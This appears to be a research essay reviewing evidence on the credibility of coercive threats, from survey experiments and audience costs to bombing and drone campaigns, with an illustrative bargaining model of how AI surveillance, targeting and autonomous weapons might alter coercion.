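| Detail in the story | Belief in the threat (5-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | −0.07 (could be chance) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

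A record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist, with no clear sign that it weakened the threat. Cebul and colleagues also estimated how much of the effects of restraint and power came through respondents' beliefs about the threat and the assurance. Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, which made respondents readier to give in, but it also made the assurance less believable, which made them readier to resist. The first effect was larger, so power helped China overall.

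That seems to conflict with the poor record of strong states in Sechser's data. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for more power to make the threat believable. If everyone already believes a coercer's threats, it may gain little from more power, and others may still trust its assurances less. The United States could be in this position when it threatens a small state, but the experiment did not include such a case.

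The estimates of how much of each effect worked through each belief are less reliable than the figures in the table. Cebul and colleagues assigned China's power and record at random but could not do the same for beliefs, so an unmeasured factor could have influenced both a person's beliefs and their willingness to resist.

Even a single episode involving another country had an effect, but the version of China's record that people read accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in how firmly they wanted to resist. The scenario is also unusual because the target is the world's leading military power and the islands are under an ally's control. A small state told to hand over its own land might give a record of restraint more weight, because it has more to lose from a second demand, or less, because it would refuse anyway.

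The results also do not show whether targets resist to protect their reputations, as Sechser argues, or because they expect further demands whatever they do. Under either explanation, targets should resist less when the coercer has kept its word.

### How observers judge resolve

Other experiments test what makes a state look determined. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) used a conjoint experiment, which varies many details at once so that researchers can compare their influence. Americans read about crises between unnamed countries and judged the countries' resolve. Respondents relied mainly on military capabilities, the stakes, past actions and costly signals. Chubb and colleagues note that education and foreign policy views made no difference to how people used this information.

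Unlike the leaders Press described, these respondents used past behaviour as well as power and interests. But the experimenters gave them each country's record alongside the military balance, while a leader in a crisis has to remember the record and decide that it is relevant. The experiment therefore shows that people will use a reputation when someone points it out to them, but it is weaker evidence that they would look for one themselves.

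Respondents also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, the opposite of what audience cost theory predicts. Downes and Sechser found only that democracies had no advantage. According to Chubb and colleagues, a later experiment by Renshon and others also found that people in the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea thought autocracies were much more likely than democracies to carry out threats of force.

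*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* presents evidence that foreign observers judge a leader's resolve partly by choices the leader makes at home.

Each side's resolve also depends on what it believes about the other's. If a target thinks the coercer is determined, it may become less willing to fight. If the coercer expects this, it has more reason to stand firm, which gives the target still more reason to yield. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* reports evidence of such reasoning from a survey experiment on "quasi-elites", a sample meant to resemble policymakers more closely than the general public does. A small change in reputation could therefore have a larger effect than experiments that measure only the first step of this reasoning suggest.

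Experiments that leave countries unnamed produce results that are easier to generalise, but they exclude people's existing feelings about a real opponent. Chubb and colleagues surveyed 13,051 people in 11 Indo-Pacific countries in 2022 about a crisis with China. In most versions, a Chinese ship and one from the respondent's country collide in disputed waters and several people die. In the versions for India and Kazakhstan, border patrols clash instead. Chinese officials demand to arrest the other side's commander and privately threaten economic punishment and, if necessary, force. Both governments keep the standoff secret.

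On average, respondents put the chance that China would use force at 64 percent and the chance that it would eventually back down at 47 percent. People who considered China militarily strong put the chance of force almost six percentage points higher than others did. People with negative feelings towards China also thought it more resolved, and these feelings predicted estimates of its resolve about as well as views of its power did.

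The survey did not randomly assign feelings about China, so people may dislike China because they already think it aggressive. Even so, it suggests a difficulty for coercers, because the people most convinced that a state will carry out its threat may be those who like it least. Chubb and colleagues suggest that this could harden opposition to compromise.

The threat in the story is secret, so no voters or party members would know if China backed down. Respondents still thought China more likely than not to use force, so they evidently did not need a public commitment to take the threat seriously. The effect of publicity can't be measured, however, because there was no public version for comparison.

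China's past use of force does not obviously explain the differences between countries. Respondents' average estimate of the chance of force was 68 percent in Vietnam, which China fought in 1979 and 1988, but 58 percent in India, which it fought in 1962. New Zealand, which has had no such experience, had the highest average, 69 percent. This comparison is rough because the land and sea scenarios differ.

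### What voters punish

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, because a leader who expects voters to punish a broken threat will try not to break one. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of them by asking Americans about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the president stays out, and in another he threatens to intervene and then stays out. The United States does not fight in either version, so any extra disapproval in the second is due to the broken threat.

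Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions. They were higher when the president backed down after fighting had begun. But *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) points out that Tomz found no evidence that they were higher when the president had only made a show of force. A leader who moves ships to tie their own hands may therefore not make backing down any more politically damaging.

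The basic result also holds outside the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, ran an audience cost experiment and three others at the same time in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The effects were largely consistent across the seven countries, though one of the four experiments failed to replicate in one important setting. The researchers compared the direction of the effects, not their size. All seven countries are democracies, so the results provide little evidence about the audience costs an autocrat would face.

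Voters can also punish a leader for breaking an assurance. Cebul and colleagues cite an experiment by Jack Levy and others in which a president who promised to stay out of a war and then entered it lost support. A public promise of restraint could make it harder for a coercer to go back on its word, much as a public threat does. This would work only if voters cared about the promise as much as the target did, and they may not if the target is unpopular.

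The target's leader also answers to voters. In a survey experiment reported in *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager found that in certain conflicts people most approved of a leader who got an equal share of whatever was in dispute. A leader with less than an equal share who wanted approval did better to take risks for a larger one. Aggressive language from the foreign leader made war more popular and compromise less so.

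Gottfried and Trager's results suggest that a leader who depends on public approval may refuse a demand that the bargaining model predicts a target will accept, if voters think the demand is unfair or feel insulted by the coercer. A public threat that makes it harder for the coercer to back down may also make it harder for the target to give in.

### The historical objection

Historical work has found much less support for audience costs than the experiments have. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found hardly any sign of the mechanism in crises since 1945. Leaders thought it unwise to commit themselves unambiguously, so they kept their threats vague. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also found little support for the theory in a study of great-power crises.

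These findings are compatible with Tomz's. Voters may be ready to punish a leader who fails to carry out a clear threat, but leaders rarely make clear threats, perhaps because they expect to be punished if they back down. In that case, audience costs do little to make real threats believable. An experiment creates the clear commitment that leaders avoid, so it can show that voters would punish a leader for backing down without showing that this often matters.

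### Costly signals and Israeli legislators

Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that tied hands and sunk costs made threats more credible to both Israeli legislators and the Israeli public. Kertzer and colleagues report that the legislators interpreted costly signals much as the American public did, and also considered democracies less resolved than autocracies.

Unlike the American respondents, the legislators differed in how credible they found particular signals, and according to Chubb and colleagues, these judgements depended strongly on how useful they believed military force to be. If other governments resemble the Knesset in this, a mobilisation that convinces one prime minister might not convince the next, and a coercer would need to know who will interpret a signal before deciding how much to spend on it.

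Governments may not think about signals in these terms. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports that policymakers who send costly signals rarely mention the logic of sinking costs, and that the evidence on whether such signals work is mixed. A government may mobilise because it expects to fight. Its opponent can still learn something from the expense, but has to guess whether the government is still trying to persuade it. Other experiments test letting a machine carry out the threat, which is another way to tie a leader's hands.

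### From the public to leaders

Researchers can learn about leaders from public samples partly because leaders respond to public opinion. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo had Israeli legislators read about a crisis, with randomly varied information about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and expected that defying the public would harm them politically.

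Leaders may reason differently from the public. Cebul and colleagues cite research in which elites were more patient than ordinary citizens and better at thinking ahead from an opponent's point of view. Belief in an assurance depends on thinking ahead, so they expect leaders to care about assurances at least as much as their respondents did. The results were similar among the respondents who most resembled policymakers.

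The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested the wider assumption that political elites differ from ordinary citizens. He compared 162 pairs of effects from experiments that researchers had run on both groups, and found that the groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. Elites and the public often hold different opinions on foreign policy, but Kertzer found that much of the difference comes from the kind of people who become elites rather than from their expertise.

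This is good evidence that the direction of an effect found in the public will often hold among leaders. It is less helpful for predicting whether a particular threat will succeed, because leaders may start out far more determined than citizens. If a record of restraint makes both groups less willing to resist by the same amount, the leaders may still refuse. Elite samples are also usually very small, so a single experiment can easily miss a real difference.

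Experience does not reliably make politicians more rational. Sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel who were given decision tasks were at least as prone to common errors as other people, and more inclined to persist with a failing course after investing in it. If leaders hate to waste what they have already spent on military exercises, these sunk costs may make it harder for them to back down, contrary to Fearon's model, and make a crisis harder to stop.

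The time available to decide may also matter. *Shooting From the Hip* (2026) argues that intuition favours retaliation and standing firm, while deliberation makes people more likely to consider negotiation and de-escalation. If this is right, survey answers given within seconds may be a poor guide to the decisions of a government that debates for weeks, but a better guide to those of a leader with an hour to decide. It would also mean that the kind of deadline Schelling recommended could, if very short, make a target more likely to refuse.

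## Air power and drones as earlier tests of cheap force

AI could let armed forces fight at lower cost and with less risk to their own people. Supporters of bombing claimed the same advantages from the First World War onwards, and the claim was revived for armed drones after the United States first killed militants with one in 2002. Both have a long record in disputes, which is some guide to what happens when one side can use force with less cost and risk.

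*Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) observed that military coercion attracts leaders because it looks like a quick and cheap solution to problems that would otherwise be expensive to solve. They very often overestimate its chances of success. Between the world wars, Britain used aircraft to control parts of its empire. In 1934 it bombed Quteibi tribesmen in Aden to make their leaders pay a fine of 500 dollars and hand over men who had raided a caravan. The only deaths were of three tribesmen who tried to take apart an unexploded bomb. A book review in the New Statesman (2017) describes this colonial policing as a model for much larger bombing campaigns, and concludes that a century of bombing has not delivered the political results its theorists hoped for.

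### What bombing has achieved

Pape studied 33 strategic air campaigns between 1917 and 1991 in which the coercer demanded something important, such as a withdrawal or a surrender. He left out small demands like the one in Aden, because a target may meet those under little or no pressure. He split campaigns in which conditions changed, which produced 40 cases. He counted a case as a success if the target met the demands before its final defeat.

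Pape rated how vulnerable each target was to punishment and to denial. Civilian vulnerability was high if at least 1 percent of the population might die despite the best precautions. Military vulnerability was high if the target could no longer be sure of holding or taking the disputed territory, even with extra effort.

| Successes | Military vulnerability high | Military vulnerability medium or low | All cases |
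|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vulnerability high | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Civilian vulnerability medium or low | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| All cases | 14 of 17 (82%) | 2 of 23 (9%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Denial worked far better than punishment. Only two attempts succeeded against targets that were less vulnerable militarily. Both involved nuclear threats, against China in 1953 and against Britain and France in 1956, and other scholars dispute both cases. Conventional bombing succeeded in none of the other 21 such cases, however much civilians suffered.

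But a government that is about to lose the disputed territory has good reason to give in, whatever is causing the defeat. Poland in 1939 and the Netherlands in 1940 count as successes for German air power, although German armies were overrunning both countries. Pape acknowledges that air power alone may not explain every outcome. Denial may therefore depend on the same expensive ground forces that air power was supposed to replace. Knowing that a government gave in also makes it easier to judge its army's position hopeless, so the ratings may overstate the pattern.

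Most of Pape's cases took place during wars, so they show how well bombing works rather than how well threatening to bomb works. Pape counts Iraq in 1991 as a success, presumably because Saddam Hussein accepted the Soviet withdrawal plan after weeks of bombing but before the ground war. Sechser counts the threat made before the bombing as a failure.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, extended the period to 1999 and used a statistical model to separate the effects of several factors. They also found that coercion was more likely to succeed when the target was more vulnerable militarily, and that civilian vulnerability had no effect. The target's type of government made no difference, but demands for a change of leadership were less likely to succeed. Coercion succeeded in 19 of their 53 cases (36 percent), according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective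 Is Air Power?* (2013). Many of these cases must also be in Pape's study, so the two studies are not independent.

The 1999 Kosovo war is probably the best evidence that air power can coerce a state at little risk to the attacker's forces. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and Serbia then withdrew its forces from Kosovo. By then, however, NATO governments were openly discussing a ground invasion and Russia was pressing Serbia to settle, so it is hard to say how much the bombing achieved by itself.

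### Aircraft as a signal of resolve

In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by a show of force succeeded much more often than threats without one. In *Flying to Fail*, Post (2019) compared air, naval and land deployments in 210 cases of compellence. Threats backed by air deployments were less likely to succeed than those backed by naval or land deployments.

Post argues that sending aircraft suggests a lack of resolve because it costs less money and puts fewer people at risk than sending ships or troops, and because a leader suffers less politically for backing down afterwards. It also does little to raise the risk of a clash or to change who would win one. Post and Sechser note in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* that theorists disagree about whether shows of force work by making it harder for leaders to back down or by shifting the balance of power. If Post is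 right, sending aircraft does little of either.

The finding may not be robust, since an earlier master's thesis by Post found that different kinds of military demonstration worked equally well. Governments that care little about a dispute may also be more likely to send aircraft rather than an army, so the choice of aircraft may not be why these threats failed.

### The dispute over cheap threats

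In her doctoral thesis, *Credibility is Not Enough*, the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States weakened its own threats by making war cheaper. War became cheaper, she writes, because the United States relied on volunteers and contractors instead of conscripts, and increasingly on air power and drones. It also shared the burden with allies, paid for wars by borrowing, and tried to limit the damage to the target.

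When using force requires little sacrifice, a determined government and a half-hearted one will both make a threat and carry it out, so the target can't tell which it faces. A target threatened by the United States expects some bombing but resists anyway, because it believes the United States will stop before using decisive force.

Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016), in *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart*, reports that targets gave in to 55 percent of American compellent threats during the Cold War but only 25 percent afterwards. The United States carried out its explicit threats whenever the target refused, so bluffing cannot explain the decline. According to captured records and his later interrogations, Saddam Hussein believed in 2003 that the United States would attack but doubted that it had the resolve to do what was necessary to overthrow him.

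Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, replies that the two percentages rest on only 19 cases, 11 from the Cold War and eight from after it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Sechser also questions three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953, the American secretary of state supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. There is no evidence that the message reached Chinese officials, and China conceded nothing it had not already agreed to.
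- In 1970, the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were in Jordan. Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that this made Syria give up its invasion, but Sechser replies that the ships were there to deter the Soviet Union, and that breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks.
- In 1972, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after heavy American bombing. It had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had to carry out its threat to get the signature.

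If these three cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser calls all three ambiguous, but there are so few cases overall that this ambiguity undermines the claim that American threats used to work better.

Sechser also questions the logic. If war were really cheap for the United States, opponents should not doubt that it would keep fighting. In his view, force was "not cheap enough". Air strikes were cheap, but beating a stubborn opponent usually required a long ground campaign, which was still very expensive. In 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, which showed Qaddafi the limits of American resolve. The United States may also have shown opponents how much casualties worried it by going to great lengths to protect its soldiers and avoid civilian deaths.

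Pfundstein Chamberlain and Sechser agree that targets often expected the first strikes but doubted that the United States would keep fighting until the end. They disagree about whether this doubt was mistaken. Pfundstein Chamberlain thinks that using cheap weapons can make a determined country look less determined than it is, while Sechser thinks that relying on them is often a sign that a country lacks determination.

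Iraq in 2003 fits neither well. The United States went on to overthrow Saddam, so he had underestimated its determination. But it had gathered an expensive invasion force on his border, which should have convinced him if cost makes threats credible.

### Whether drones make threats more credible

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that cheap weapons can make a threat more believable because the coercer can afford to keep using them. Her 2014 essay *Deterrence in the Drone Age* compares the costs. A Reaper, one of the main American armed drones, cost about $12 million, while an F-22 fighter cost ten times as much. Keeping one American service member in Afghanistan for a year cost an estimated $2.1 million.

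Sending troops shows a government is willing to start a war, but voters may turn against the war as casualties rise. A government can threaten to send drones "all day long, with no risk to me", and the target has less reason to expect it to give up. In an article quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), Zegart added that AI and automatic refuelling could let drones keep other drones flying for as long as it takes to win.

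In 2018, Zegart published a survey of 259 experienced foreign military officers. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that they answered it between 2015 and 2017 while attending the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. Zegart concluded that costly threats may be less credible than theorists assume, and that drones may be a better sign of resolve because they would let a coercer sustain a long campaign, punish precisely with more certainty, and inflict heavy losses on the target at very low cost to the coercer.

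Zegart limited the prediction to states with armed drones that confront states without them. It was also about the next generation of drones, in effect fighter jets without pilots, rather than Reapers or small quadcopters.

These officers were better placed than most survey respondents to judge a military threat, but they came from countries friendly enough with Washington to send them there. An officer may also believe that a drone campaign would last for years and still think his country should endure it.

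Other research suggests that drones signal less commitment than crewed aircraft do. For CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, current and former American officials and operators discussed four scenarios. Most began by saying they would treat drones and crewed aircraft alike, but they came to agree that a drone sends a less provocative political signal.

*Weird Birds* (Schulman 2018) describes a survey in which American experts and members of the public were more willing to escalate after losing a crewed aircraft than after losing a drone, as were players in later war games. Indian respondents made less of a distinction. The think tank CNAS recruited the 259 members of the American public online, as a convenience sample. If losing a drone creates little pressure to fight, then sending one does little to commit a leader to fighting.

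Schulman also cites research suggesting that presidents who avoid risk are more likely to use drones for air strikes. A target that knows this could take the use of drones as a sign of caution, as Sechser's argument would predict.

A drone can still start a serious clash. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace and then bombed the Syrian base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel responded by attacking 12 more Syrian and Iranian targets.

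### What drones did in Pakistan

The longest early drone campaign, run by the United States in Pakistan, targeted armed groups rather than a state. It grew from 36 strikes in 2008 to 122 in 2010. *Is Technology the Answer?* (Walsh 2018) reviews evidence that terrorist attacks tended to increase after strikes that killed militants, especially in cities far from where the drones were operating, but not after strikes that killed civilians.

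Walsh suggests that the militants were trying to coerce the United States in return. They could not easily attack it, but they could punish Pakistan's government for helping it. The drones may also have pushed rival groups together. Drone operators can watch a man for hours without learning which organisation he belongs to, so members of groups that the United States had no wish to attack were in danger too. Staying out of the fight protected them less, and working with the United States' enemies became more attractive.

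The low cost of drone strikes made this worse. The campaign began with the leaders of groups like al-Qaeda and spread to lower-level fighters and to groups whose main enemy was Pakistan. A coercer that keeps adding targets because each strike is cheap will struggle to convince anyone that complying will keep them safe. Walsh also warns that public enthusiasm for drones may make threats to use other kinds of force less believable.

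Pakistan is an imperfect test of drones as a tool of coercion. Pfundstein (2013) argued in *Compellent Military Threats in U.S. Foreign Policy* that the United States was using drones as brute force, to kill people it considered dangerous rather than to change their behaviour.

### What drones have done since 2018

When Zegart published the survey, nine countries had used armed drones in combat and at least 20 more were developing them, according to Stanford News. The US Government Accountability Office counted 41 countries with some kind of drone programme, armed or unarmed, in 2005 and at least 76 by 2012. Zegart's window of opportunity, in which only one side has drones, is therefore closing for many pairs of states.

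The 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia came close to the one-sided contest Zegart described. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian armour and air defences in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia then agreed to hand over districts that its side still held. But Azerbaijan had first fought for six weeks and captured the strategic town of Shusha. This looks like what Pape calls denial, with drones helping an army to win, rather than a threat that drones made believable.

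Russia's war against Ukraine supports Zegart's claim that drones make long campaigns easier to sustain. From the autumn of 2022, Russia attacked Ukrainian cities and power stations with Iranian-designed drones as well as missiles, and Ukraine later sent its own drones against Russian oil refineries. Three years later, both countries were still attacking, but neither had accepted the other's main demands. Each could believe the attacks would continue and still prefer enduring them to conceding.

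Cheap drones have also let weaker actors harm stronger ones. In November 2023, the Houthi movement, which controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, demanding that Israel end its war in Gaza. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead, and American warships fired missiles costing a million dollars or more at drones that probably cost tens of thousands. The attacks were expensive for the Houthis' opponents but did not make Israel stop the war.

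Zegart expected drones to let a coercer hurt its target badly while losing little itself. In the Red Sea, drones did this for the Houthis, a poor movement facing the world's most powerful navy. A strong state can therefore no longer assume that it will lose little in a drone war, because its target may be able to answer with cheap drones of its own. The attacker's advantage may not last. As Zegart predicted, opponents are finding countermeasures, including guns, jamming and cheaper interceptors.

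Few, if any, states are known to have given way since 2018 merely because another state threatened to use drones. A successful threat might have escaped notice, but the well-known drone campaigns all involved extensive attacks.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like bombers and drones, AI mainly makes it cheaper to attack, not to occupy a country or change its government. If a state refuses a demand because it doubts the coercer will occupy it or change its government, faster and cheaper strikes give it little reason to change its mind. AI could also tempt coercers to keep adding targets, as the United States did in its drone campaign in Pakistan.

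The comparison is weaker where AI improves the search for targets. Pape's results suggest that a coercer gains more by threatening an opponent's ability to fight than by hurting its civilians. AI software could make that kind of threat possible against hidden launchers and dispersed units that older aircraft could not find. However, Pape's 82 percent success rate might not carry over, because armies helped produce many of those successes. Better surveillance may also not reveal people's loyalties or intentions, such as which group a Pakistani militant belonged to.

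AI is also harder to display than an aircraft. A target can see bombers arrive at a nearby base, but it may not know that the coercer has installed better targeting software. Unless the coercer demonstrates what the software can do, the software may influence the target even less than an air deployment would.

Drones have also reduced the need for pilots in the air, but crews still fly many of them remotely, and soldiers still have to hold ground. Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of operators, which would make long air campaigns easier to sustain. Sechser's objection would be met only if machines could also take over much of the work of a ground war, including holding a hostile city. Experience with bombers and drones provides no evidence about whether machines could do that.

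## How AI surveillance, targeting and autonomous weapons enter the bargaining model

Each of the three AI capabilities would change a different part of Sechser's bargaining model. Autonomous weapons would mainly lower the coercer's cost of war. Surveillance would give the coercer more information about the target, and targeting software would raise the target's cost of war and the coercer's chance of winning. Changing these numbers in the model's example shows what effects each capability could have. The results are only illustrative because nobody has measured how much AI changes any of these quantities.

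In that example, the coercer has a 0.60 chance of winning a war, which would reduce its own payoff by 0.15, a tough target's by 0.05 and a weak target's by 0.25. Both types of target accept a demand of 0.65, but only a weak one accepts 0.85. The coercer risks war by making the larger demand if τ, the probability that the target is tough, is below a threshold of 0.50.

### Autonomous weapons and the cost of war

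Suppose autonomous weapons cut the coercer's cost of war from 0.15 to 0.05, because it loses fewer soldiers and cheaper equipment. The threshold rises to 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. If τ is 0.6, the coercer switches from demanding 0.65, which it always got, to demanding 0.85, which fails 60 percent of the time.

The coercer takes this risk because its average payoff from war has risen from 0.45 to 0.55, just enough to raise its average gain slightly, from 0.65 to 0.67. The failure rate jumps sharply because τ is 0.6, which lies between the old threshold and the new one. If τ were 0.4, the coercer would have taken the risk anyway, and if τ were 0.7, it would still be cautious. If every value of τ is equally likely, the failure rate rises from 12.5 to 22 percent.

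Lowering the cost of war may still help a coercer whose threats nobody believes. Sechser's model leaves out the problem of disbelief by assuming that a refusal always leads to war. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) assume that a state is willing to fight only if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its cost of war. A state with a 0.60 chance of winning a prize worth 1 would be bluffing if war cost it 0.65, but not if war cost it 0.55. They also point out that in Fearon's models, a determined state can prove its resolve with a smaller costly signal when war costs less.

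*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), from a Harvard study group, argues that autonomous weapons let armed forces project power precisely and cheaply, which makes threats more credible without a large mobilisation. It adds that these weapons create new opportunities for unintended escalation.

Sterbenz and Trager expect autonomous weapons to make threats more credible only when the coercer is much stronger than the target. If the target can do serious damage to the coercer's society, the weapons reduce the coercer's losses from using force but do little to reduce its total losses from the war. The coercer then still needs signals that involve real sacrifice or risk, such as a tripwire force, a small body of troops stationed where an attack would kill them and so push their government into war.

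Even a much stronger coercer could lose some ways of showing resolve. As machines replace crewed ships and soldiers, governments may decide that a tripwire force is too expensive for a limited dispute. Sterbenz and Trager expect them to stake their reputations more often instead, which in some cases would make conflict more likely. Part of their evidence that machines lower the cost of war comes from remotely piloted drones, so it is a weak basis for estimating how much more a state would save by removing the remote pilot.

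*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security leaders. They warned that AI could lower the political cost of war and make "riskless warfare" seem normal, but none was confident of predicting its effects. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, thought that the military impact would depend mainly on how well militaries absorb the technology. A government that buys autonomous weapons may therefore not get the lower cost of war that the example assumes.

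Robots may also affect voters' support for war less than these experts fear. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention, and that moral arguments influenced support the most.

### Surveillance and what the coercer knows

Now suppose the coercer uses surveillance to judge whether the target is tough or weak, and is right 80 percent of the time. In 100 crises with τ at 0.6, 60 targets are tough and 40 are weak. The coercer correctly identifies 48 of the tough targets and mistakes the other 12 for weak. It correctly identifies 32 of the weak targets and mistakes the other eight for tough.

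Of the 44 targets that look weak, 12 (27 percent) are actually tough. That share is below both thresholds, so the coercer asks these targets for 0.85 whether its losses from war would be 0.15 or 0.05. Of the 56 that look tough, 86 percent are tough, so it asks them for 0.65. The only targets that refuse are the 12 tough ones it mistook for weak.

| Coercer's cost of war | Surveillance | Demand | Threats that fail | Coercer's average gain |
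|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | none | 0.65 | 0% | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | none | 0.85 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 80% accurate | 0.65 or 0.85 | 12% | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 80% accurate | 0.65 or 0.85 | 12% | 0.70 |

Surveillance makes the low-cost coercer's threats fail less often and the higher-cost coercer's fail more often, yet both coercers gain. Before surveillance, the low-cost coercer asked every target for 0.85. It now avoids 48 wars but asks too little of eight weak targets. The higher-cost coercer used to ask every target for 0.65. It now gets 0.20 more from each of 32 weak targets, which outweighs its losses from 12 wars it would have avoided before. Better information therefore does not always make threats more successful, because a cautious coercer may use it to make riskier demands.

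Either coercer fails 18 percent of the time with a 70 percent accurate reading, but only 6 percent of the time with a 90 percent accurate one. Leaders may also trust a reading more than they should. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn about automation bias in decisions about going to war, which is the tendency to accept what a computer produces. If leaders believed that a reading was 80 percent accurate when it was really 60 percent, their threats would fail 24 percent of the time. The higher-cost coercer would then gain no more on average than if it had ignored the reading.

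Surveillance may never reveal resolve with anything like 80 percent accuracy. Satellites and drones can photograph a missile launcher, but not a government's willingness to accept losses, which its leaders may not know until the crisis comes. Software can learn to recognise a tank from thousands of labelled pictures, but it would have far fewer examples to learn from when judging resolve. Sechser's dataset contains only 210 threats, and they involve very different governments. AI can help transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, but leaders sometimes mislead the people they are talking to.

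Lonergan thinks AI could improve deterrence by helping states judge each other's capabilities and intentions, if the algorithms are reliable and the data are not too biased. But the security analyst Nishank Motwani argues in *How AI Will Impact Deterrence*, published in The National Interest, that no amount of data can capture how leaders perceive an opponent. In one of Motwani's examples, an American AI system interprets Chinese military exercises as preparation for an attack on Taiwan and recommends sending aircraft carriers. Chinese leaders then have to guess why the carriers came and whether people or software made the judgement behind the move.

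Better information about a target's forces can still prevent misjudgements like Stalin's in Finland. If a coercer thinks its chance of winning is 0.80 when it is 0.60, it will expect even a tough target to accept a demand of 0.85, but a tough target will refuse. Better surveillance of the target's army could correct that mistake even if it revealed nothing about resolve.

Targets can also try to deceive the sensors. *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) reports that when the European Union used AI to intercept more people smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers responded by sending out misleading mobile phone data. A weak target has a similar reason to mislead a coercer by looking tough. If every weak target succeeded, the only targets that still looked weak would be tough ones that the system had misread. A coercer that trusted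 the system would then make its largest demands only of targets certain to refuse.

### Targeting software and the target's fear of punishment

Software that finds and ranks military targets faster could make the coercer more likely to win and war more painful for the other side. Suppose that it raises the coercer's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.65 and the target's cost of war by a fifth, to 0.06 if it is tough and 0.30 if it is weak. The safe demand rises to 0.71 and the risky one to 0.95. If the coercer's own cost is still 0.15, the threshold rises only to 0.53. A τ of 0.6 is still above that, so the coercer still makes the safe demand and succeeds, but gets 0.71 instead of 0.65.

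This is the most favorable result for a coercer, but it no longer holds when autonomous weapons are added. If these weapons cut the coercer's cost to 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.69. The coercer then asks for 0.95 and fails 60 percent of the time.

The result also depends on whom the software endangers. A tough government may accept heavy losses in its army, but its leaders may fear their own deaths as much as a weak government's leaders do. If a threat to leaders added 0.05 to the cost of war for both types, and all else matched the original example, the threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.44. The coercer would gamble less often, because tough and weak targets would both give up more and the difference between them would matter less.

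However, a coercer that can find a leader before he complies can probably find him afterwards, so its promise to spare him is hard to believe. Pauly discussed the wider problem of assurance in Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar’s take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), an interview published after American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pauly thought the Trump administration had given assurance too little attention in its earlier diplomacy with Iran.

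Sechser's model has no punishment for targets that comply, but it is easy to add. Suppose targeting software raises a weak target's cost of war from 0.25 to 0.30. The most it would concede then rises from 0.85 to 0.90. But if the target thinks there is a 50 percent chance of suffering the same harm after complying, it expects to avoid only 0.15 by giving in. The most it would concede then falls to 0.75, which is less than before the coercer had the software.

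The coercer must also be able to stop the punishment if the target complies. Lonergan argues that speed and autonomy could make a threatened punishment more credible but weaken reassurance, because a target may doubt that anyone could call off the attack in time. This doubt could weaken reassurance even if the coercer had kept full control.

A coercer who kills leaders instead of just threatening them also changes who is left to negotiate. A Miami Herald commentary notes that Iran appointed Khamenei's son to succeed him within little more than a week, and argues that the killings opened no path to coercion or negotiation.

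### The difficulty of demonstrating software

Suppose that secret software raises the coercer's chance of winning a war from 0.60 to 0.65, but the target still believes it is 0.60. The target is then no more willing to give in. A tough target still refuses any demand above 0.65, and a weak one refuses any demand above 0.85. The coercer, however, expects to do better in a war, so it will now risk the larger demand if the chance that the target is tough is below 0.57, up from 0.50.

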